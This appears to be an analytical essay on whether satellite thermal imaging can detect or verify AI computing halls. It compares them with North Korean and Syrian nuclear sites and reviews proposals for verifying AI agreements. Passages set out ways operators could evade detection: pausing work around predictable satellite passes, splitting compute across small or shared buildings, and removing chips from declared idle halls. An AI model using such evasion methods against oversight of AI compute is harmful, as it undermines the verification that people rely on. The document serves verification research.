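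A smaller study separated the computers from the buildings. The Pulitzer Center published an analysis by Amenaza Roboto, a Uruguayan journalism group, of a single 12-megawatt data centre in the town of Pando. The group used Landsat images from 2000 to 2025, left out the years of construction, and compared the site with two nearby industrial buildings that had no heavy cooling. The data centre's site became 2.1°C warmer relative to its surroundings. The analysis divided the rise like this:

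- About 0.2°C was a background trend.
- About 1.6°C came from replacing plants with buildings and pavement.
- About 0.3°C came from running the servers and their cooling.

The last figure is physically plausible. If the ground within 150 metres stayed 0.32°C warmer, it would lose an extra 230 to 340 kilowatts, using the same rates of heat loss as Masley. That is 2 to 3 percent of 12 megawatts, within Masley's guess for how much heat reaches the ground. (The data centre never ran at full capacity, so the true share would be somewhat higher.)

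Amenaza Roboto puts the probability of a chance result at less than one in a billion, based on about 32,900 temperature readings. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the readings come from one data centre and two comparison buildings, and neighbouring readings on the same day are far from independent. The servers also arrived with the new building, so the 0.3°C estimate depends on how well the model corrected for the new surfaces. An unusually dark roof could account for some of it.

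Even if the figure is exactly right, it is an average over years and much smaller than the stated error of any one Landsat reading, so a single image could not show whether the servers were on that day. The Pando study is evidence that a data centre's operation can leave a trace in free images, but the larger study by Marinoni and colleagues mostly detected construction.

### Operators can switch a hall off

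A running reactor needs constant cooling, and its operators still have to remove decay heat after a shutdown. They can lower the power or shut down for a few days, but frequent shutdowns are awkward and each one delays plutonium production.

Computing is far more flexible than running a reactor. Operators can save a program's progress, cut the power, and resume later from the same point. Once switched off, the computers don't produce anything like a reactor's decay heat. Even during normal work, the power demand of AI chips swings so steeply that NVIDIA builds capacitors into its racks to smooth it.

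This makes it possible to hide from a satellite by stopping work when it comes over, since Landsat and HotSat-2 pass at predictable times of day. The coolers would stay warm only briefly. If the pipes of a 25-megawatt hall hold 200 tonnes of water at 50°C, cooling it to 20°C means removing about 25 gigajoules, which takes 17 minutes at the hall's normal rate. The rate falls as the water cools, so half an hour or a bit more is a reasonable guess.

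If the operators stopped for an hour around each of two satellite passes a day, they would lose 8 percent of their computing time, a loss they could tolerate. More satellites would make this much harder. SatVu hopes for 20 passes a day, and stopping for an hour around each would leave only four hours for computing.

However, owners have a financial reason to keep a hall running. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a hall whose computers draw 25 megawatts costs roughly $950 million, and its chips become outdated within a few years. An owner who isn't worried about satellites will want to run them nearly all the time, which would make the hall look almost as steady as a reactor. The owner could still choose to shut the hall down, whereas a reactor's operators have to keep cooling it.

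They can also spread the work over time or between halls. A job that needs 100 megawatts for a month could run at 25 megawatts for four months, or in four 25-megawatt halls at once. The total heat would be about the same on the same chips, but each hall would give off heat at the rate of the 5 MWe reactor instead of the ELWR. Splitting one training run between distant halls slows it down if the chips have to wait for data from each other.

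A cold thermal image is therefore weaker evidence of inactivity at a hall than at a reactor. Three cold images taken at the same hour on different days could all miss a running hall for the same reason. Images taken at irregular times would be much more informative if the operators couldn't predict them.

### What the computers are doing

The computers at the bitcoin mine in Texas guess numbers to earn cryptocurrency, and a thermal image can't distinguish their heat from that of AI chips. An analyst might be able to tell them apart using photographs of the cooling equipment, news of chip deliveries or a company's own statements.

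Heat also cannot show who is using the computers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* covers another Memphis site, whose computers draw about 340 megawatts. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's capacity, although another company, SpaceXAI, owns the chips. The chips could have stayed just as hot when the user changed.

Distinguishing training from other AI work is slightly more promising, but still hard. Training a large model can keep thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, while the work of answering users' questions tends to increase when people are awake. Analysts might notice this daily pattern with 20 thermal images a day, but not with one or two. The pattern would be weak evidence, because operators can fill the quiet hours with other work, and many sites train models and answer questions at the same time.

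The amount of computing is uncertain too. The plutonium that the 5 MWe reactor makes per megawatt-day changes only slowly, but the computing done per megawatt depends on the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 810 H100s (an older NVIDIA chip) per megawatt and that Colossus 2 has about 1,180. If an owner replaced old chips with new ones and kept the power the same, the hall could do much more computing without giving off more heat.

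Sometimes a building's heat comes from more than one user. Epoch AI lists a 17-megawatt AI cluster in Atlanta that occupies part of a building with several tenants. The cluster gives off not much less heat than the 5 MWe reactor, but the tenants share the site's cooling, so the heat seen at the building's fans could come from the AI cluster, a neighbour's servers, or both.

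## Finding a hidden site rather than watching a known one

Analysts already knew where Yongbyon's reactors were when they began using satellite images to judge whether the reactors were running. Anyone looking for a hidden computing hall has to find the building first, and a test that works well on a known site can be almost useless for finding an unknown one.

### Searching 10,000 buildings

Suppose a country has 10,000 warm industrial sites, and one of them is a hidden AI hall. Suppose also that a thermal test flags 70 percent of AI halls and wrongly flags 5 percent of other sites. (Both rates are made up. The 70 percent is better than Beyond Parallel managed with Yongbyon's reactors.)

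The test would produce about 500 false alarms and have a 30 percent chance of missing the hall. Each flagged site would have only about a one in 700 chance of being the hall.

The same test would work well at Yongbyon. If a known reactor is equally likely to be on or off, a positive result raises the chance that it is on to 93 percent. In both cases a positive result multiplies the odds by 14 (70 divided by 5), which turns even odds into 14 to 1 but odds of 1 to 9,999 into only 14 to 9,999.

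Repeating the test helps less than it would if the errors were independent, because a foundry that is hot today will probably be hot next week too. With independent errors, requiring a positive result in three separate images would cut the false alarms to about one, though it would also cut the chance of detecting the hall to 34 percent.

Adding a different kind of evidence works better. If analysts looked at sharp photographs of the 500 sites, and only 2 percent of ordinary sites had both a large electrical substation and rows of coolers, about ten false alarms would remain, few enough for inspectors to visit.

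A false alarm can take months to resolve. In August 1998, the press reported American suspicions about an underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ni in North Korea. American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. CSIS Beyond Parallel's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) cites that inspection as a reason not to call any North Korean site nuclear until outsiders have visited it.

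### Centrifuge halls use very little power

North Korea's uranium enrichment halls resemble hidden computing sites more closely than its reactors do. The halls contain rows of gas centrifuges, electrical machines that spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes. The buildings look ordinary from above and have no large outlet into a river.

Enrichment halls also give off very little heat. North Korean officials told Hecker in 2010 that their first hall had a capacity of 8,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) a year. Modern commercial centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit. Even if North Korea's machines used four times as much, the hall would draw only about 180 kilowatts on average, roughly as much as one rack of NVIDIA's newest AI chips.

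All of North Korea's uranium enrichment may need less power than a small AI hall. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) quotes an estimate by VERTIC, a British group that studies treaty verification, that the country's enrichment capacity is 90,900 separative work units a year. On the same assumptions, running that capacity takes between 0.5 and 2 megawatts. VERTIC thinks it is enough to make about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year.

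So the centrifuge halls are a good comparison only for small computing sites. A 25-megawatt AI hall would give off about 140 times as much heat as the first centrifuge hall.

### The hall that officials had to point out

The world learned about that first hall because North Korea showed it to visitors. In November 2010, officials showed Hecker the ELWR's construction site and also took him to a building in Yongbyon's fuel fabrication plant. He had been in the same building in February 2008, when it was a workshop for making reactor fuel rods. This time he saw more than a thousand centrifuges through a window, and the officials said there were 2,000.

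They also said that construction had begun in April 2009, the month the inspectors left. North Korea announced progress with enrichment that September, so outsiders had reason to look for a plant. The building was about 120 metres long, with a blue roof visible in satellite images. Even so, Hecker wrote that the plant had gone undetected in the middle of the site. Governments may have known more than they said. The work took place inside an existing building, so satellites could not photograph a new hall under construction.

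Thermal images of the hall have been ambiguous even though analysts now know where it is. Beyond Parallel found that the hall was warm in March 2021, when ordinary photographs showed no significant activity, and took the warmth as a sign that it was running. But the main government office building in the neighbouring town was also warm, apparently because it was well heated. Someone searching for a hidden plant could have flagged the offices too.

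The later study shows the problem more clearly. The UN Panel of Experts judged that the centrifuge hall ran continuously from at least February 2022 to February 2024. Beyond Parallel lists thermal results for 24 of those months:

| Season | Strong pattern | Weak or no pattern |
|---|---|---|
| December to February | 0 | 7 |
| March to November | 11 | 6 |

Centrifuges normally run day and night at a constant speed, so the heat inside should hardly have changed. Most of the variation probably came from sunshine on the dark roofs, as at the plutonium plant. Some of the 11 strong patterns may therefore have had little to do with the centrifuges, even though the hall was running when they appeared.

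### Kangson

Analysts found another suspected enrichment plant, just outside Pyongyang, because its name leaked. In mid-2018, press reports said American intelligence called the site Kangson. *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (Panda, 2018) explains that this was an old name for the town of Chollima. Jeffrey Lewis and his team at the Middlebury Institute then examined the large buildings in the area and ruled out most of them.

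The name made the search far easier. If the town had 20 candidate buildings, one that tested positive in the test described above would have a 42 percent chance of being the right one, compared with 0.14 percent if there were 10,000 candidates.

One clue was heat. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, the roof of the main hall was bare while snow covered the roofs around it. Lewis told Panda that the team couldn't say whether the building was an enrichment plant. A separate American government source confirmed to Panda that it was the site known as Kangson. Another source said that the United States had noticed construction there in 2007 but hadn't suspected a nuclear purpose until 2010. The main building had looked finished from outside since January 2003.

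38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) argued that the building was more likely a workshop for making centrifuge parts. The main objections were:

- It had no visible air conditioning units, unlike the enrichment plants at Yongbyon and at Kahuta in Pakistan.
- Its windows suggested a second floor, which would be an odd place for centrifuges because they usually stand on heavy concrete pads.
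- UN member states watching the site hadn't seen any deliveries of uranium cylinders, though a full-size plant would need 40 to 60 a year.

Melting snow on the roof couldn't show which explanation was right, because a machine workshop is also warm. Some snow had melted from the roof even in January 2003, when workers were still building the interior.

The dispute continued when North Korea added an annex at Kangson in 2024. 38 North's *Construction at North Korea’s Kangson Facility* (2024) concluded from the annex's floor plan that it would hold small storage rooms, workshops or offices. That September, state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, among centrifuges at an unnamed plant. NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) reported that the plant was probably Kangson. Daily NK's *Kangson conundrum* reported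 that Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, still doubted this because he thought it made no sense to put centrifuges on the ground floor with offices above.

The evidence now favours enrichment at Kangson. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026) reports that the IAEA calls the site an enrichment site and has seen signs that the annex began operating in January 2026. North Korea's newest plant, at Yongbyon, has centrifuges on both floors, so the argument about the second floor looks much weaker than it did in 2020.

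An analyst looking for hidden computing could miss a site by ruling out every building without visible air conditioners. That rule would have excluded the enrichment plant at Kangson. Lewis and Lair (2025) estimate in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* that Kangson's main hall holds 3,936 centrifuges. At 50 to 200 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment, these would draw about 90 to 360 kilowatts, which needs little cooling equipment.

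### The second plant at Yongbyon

Analysts identified the newest plant much faster, again with little help from heat. Construction began in mid-December 2024, and by June 2025 the IAEA had pointed out that the building resembled Kangson, as had Lewis and Lair. Its central hall was about 95 metres long and 24 metres wide. The first two enrichment halls at Yongbyon are 93 metres long, as are the original ones at Kahuta, whose director helped North Korea start its programme.

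Lewis and Lair worked out that the new building could hold 24, 28 or 32 cascades (groups of connected centrifuges), depending on how tightly North Korea packed them. A year later, the IAEA put the maximum at 28.

By April 2026, Beyond Parallel had also noted a power line, probable standby generators, fuel tanks and cooling units. Kurs reports that the IAEA saw signs in early 2026 that part of the cooling system was running. This evidence supported the idea that the building was nearly ready for use, but it did not show what the building was for, because many kinds of factory need power and cooling.

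North Korea itself published the strongest evidence. Kim visited a new enrichment plant on 3 June 2026, and state media published photographs without saying where the plant was, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. The IAEA compared the photographs with satellite images taken during the building's construction and concluded that they showed the new plant at Yongbyon.

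That comparison needed pictures from the right months. The Korea Times reports that North Korea built the latest extension to its original Yongbyon plant between mid-September and late October 2026. The Kangson annex took about two months, according to the IAEA. Someone who photographed these sites once a year could easily have missed the construction, with no way to take the missing pictures later.

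This method would be harder to use on AI computing halls. North Korea seems to use similar floor plans, and it built the new plant inside a complex that many people already watched. But computing halls come in many shapes, and owners can put computers in existing buildings, as North Korea did with its first centrifuges.

### The reactor in Syria

Syria's secret reactor near Deir Ezzor, in the east of the country, had no waste heat to find because it had not yet started up when Israel bombed it in September 2007.

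In April 2008, American intelligence officials described how they had identified the reactor. They had learned that Syria and North Korea were working together on something in the region, and they searched satellite images and found a large building near the Euphrates. They couldn't tell what it was for, partly because it had no visible cooling system. In spring 2007, they obtained photographs from inside the building, which showed a reactor very similar to the 5 MWe one at Yongbyon.

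Official confirmation took much longer. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) says that Syria's recent cooperation allowed the IAEA to confirm that the building was a reactor under construction. The agency also confirmed that Syria had made fuel for it at one undeclared site and stored the fuel at another.

The Americans learned roughly where to look from a tip, found the building in satellite images, and identified it from photographs taken inside. A search for waste heat would have missed it at every stage because it wasn't yet producing any. A hidden computing hall would also be cold until it was powered on, so a thermal search couldn't find one in time to stop its construction.

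### What AI verification proposals expect from satellites

Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the development of the most powerful AI systems. Such agreements would need a way to find computing that a country hadn't declared, and proposals have included satellites from early on.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) called infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centres, because AI chips give off so much heat. Plenty of other industrial equipment is hot too. The paper also proposed monitoring electricity use and tracking components through customs data, which would help tell a data centre from a foundry.

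Later proposals gave satellites a more limited role. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says analysts are unlikely to be able to tell AI data centres from others in ordinary satellite images, and may not be able to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. The paper says cooling equipment may be the best clue, and also suggests using infrared to look for buildings whose temperature stays nearly constant all day.

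Looking for buildings that stay warm both day and night is better than looking for warm buildings in general, because it excludes dark roofs heated by the sun and workshops that close in the evening, which cool down at night. But some refineries and steelworks run all night, so many false alarms would remain. Analysts would also need day and night images of each site, and Landsat takes few pictures at night.

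Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), write that satellite and infrared images could help find hidden sites, especially when combined with inspections. They also propose asking data centre suppliers for information, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, since a large site needs researchers, hardware vendors and cooling technicians, any of whom might reveal it.

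The record in North Korea and Syria supports combining these methods, because a leaked name, a guided tour and photographs taken inside did more to reveal hidden plants there than any thermal image.

### How large does a hall have to be?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing an AI agreement into three jobs: controlling the chips in monitored halls, making sure new chips go only to those halls, and finding chips that are already hidden. They argue that as a violation requires less computing, finding hidden chips is the first of these to become impractical. Smaller halls look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to check.

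They put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. This is plausible for a site with its coolers in plain view, but it depends heavily on the kind of image. Landsat would probably miss even a 25-megawatt hall with dry coolers. A sharp photograph would easily show the fans, but someone would have to look at that building and recognise them. A site below the limit can also do more computing each year, because newer chips do more with each megawatt.

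A very large hall would probably be hard to hide because it needs a big power supply, a lot of construction and a way to get rid of its heat. Burying it wouldn't solve the heat problem. In a year, a 25-megawatt hall gives off enough heat to warm 18 million cubic metres of rock, a cube about 260 metres on each side, by 20°C. Heat spreads only about 10 metres through rock in that time, so the surrounding rock couldn't absorb most of it, and the operators would have to remove it with air or water.

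Chip sales also leave records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. To hide hundreds of thousands of chips, a country would have to get them without traceable sales.

But knowing who owns a chip is different from knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of sites covers only about 15 percent of those chips. It deliberately concentrates on big, visible sites, so a more thorough search would find more, but the gap is still large. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of about a kilowatt per chip, 100,000 missing chips would fill ten 10-megawatt halls.

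Heat that comes out of the ground can also be hard to attribute, because a thermal image might show a warm vent without showing what is underneath. Scher and Thiergart suggest using existing methods for detecting underground construction, which could find the digging before there is any heat. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser examined undersea sites and concluded that underground or disguised sites on land are a more likely way to evade an agreement.

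Computers that share a site with another large user of power are also difficult to spot. If a factory gives off 100 megawatts of heat and a computer hall inside it adds 5, the total rises by only 5 percent. Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment are often off by much more than that. Electricity records could show the increase, but someone would still have to rule out the factory's own machines as the cause.

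Splitting the computing among many small halls makes each one harder to see, but it also gives investigators more chances. If there were 20 halls and a search had a 10 percent chance of flagging each, it would flag at least one 88 percent of the time. One discovery might lead to the others through shared staff, suppliers or network connections. But the search would flag only two real halls on average, and investigators would have to pick them out from hundreds or thousands of false alarms.

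A site using hundreds of megawatts therefore seems hard to keep hidden from a serious search, while one using a few megawatts might stay hidden for years. How much such small sites matter depends on how much computing a violation requires, which could fall as AI developers find more efficient methods.

### Checking that a declared hall stays idle

The methods used at Yongbyon would be most useful for checking that a declared computing hall stays switched off, because its location is already known. Inspectors could also get images of the hall from when it was definitely off and when it was definitely on, which analysts have never had for the ELWR.

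An agreement might well need such a check. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a rule from the proposed superintelligence treaty that would require operators to power off any hardware whose use inspectors couldn't verify. Inspectors would then keep confirming that it was off.

Satellites could do part of this. Suppose that a thermal image has a 70 percent chance of showing that a hall is running, that the images come at times the operators can't predict, and that their errors are independent. The number needed depends on how much the operators cheat:

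| Share of the time the hall secretly runs | Chance that one image shows it | Images needed for a 95 percent chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| All the time | 70% | 3 |
| Half the time | 35% | 7 |
| A tenth of the time | 7% | 42 |

If 5 percent of images of an idle hall wrongly showed it running, 42 images would produce about two false alarms. That is manageable if inspectors can visit, but a serious problem if each alarm leads to a public accusation. The earlier images of the hall when it was switched off would help reduce the errors, though inspectors would need new ones after any major renovation, since the 5 MWe reactor's roof looked much colder after its 2025 refurbishment.

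Thermal images would also miss a hall that ran only a few of its computers. If a 100-megawatt hall secretly used 3 percent of its capacity, the extra 3 megawatts might not show up from orbit, but an electricity meter would record them immediately. Power records would also cover the hours between satellite passes. Inspectors would need to check that the meter covered every connection and that the hall had no generators of its own. Satellites could check the records independently, because an owner who tampered with a meter would still have to get rid of the heat.

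Neither heat nor power records would show that the chips were still in a shut-down hall. Unlike a reactor, chips can be quietly trucked away. If the owner moved them to a hidden site, the empty hall would be cold and use almost no electricity, as the agreement required.

Inspectors would therefore have to count the chips. A 100-megawatt hall with 40,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin processors has about 556 racks. If the owner had removed about 2,000 processors by emptying 28 racks, inspectors who opened 60 racks at random would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one empty rack. Seals and cameras could reduce the number of visits.

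They would also need to see the rest of the building. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a data centre against its design, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, to make sure it has no hidden rooms full of computers. The agency also relied on access at Yongbyon. It kept inspectors there throughout the freeze that began in 1994, even though the 5 MWe reactor's cooling tower would have helped show from outside whether the reactor was running.
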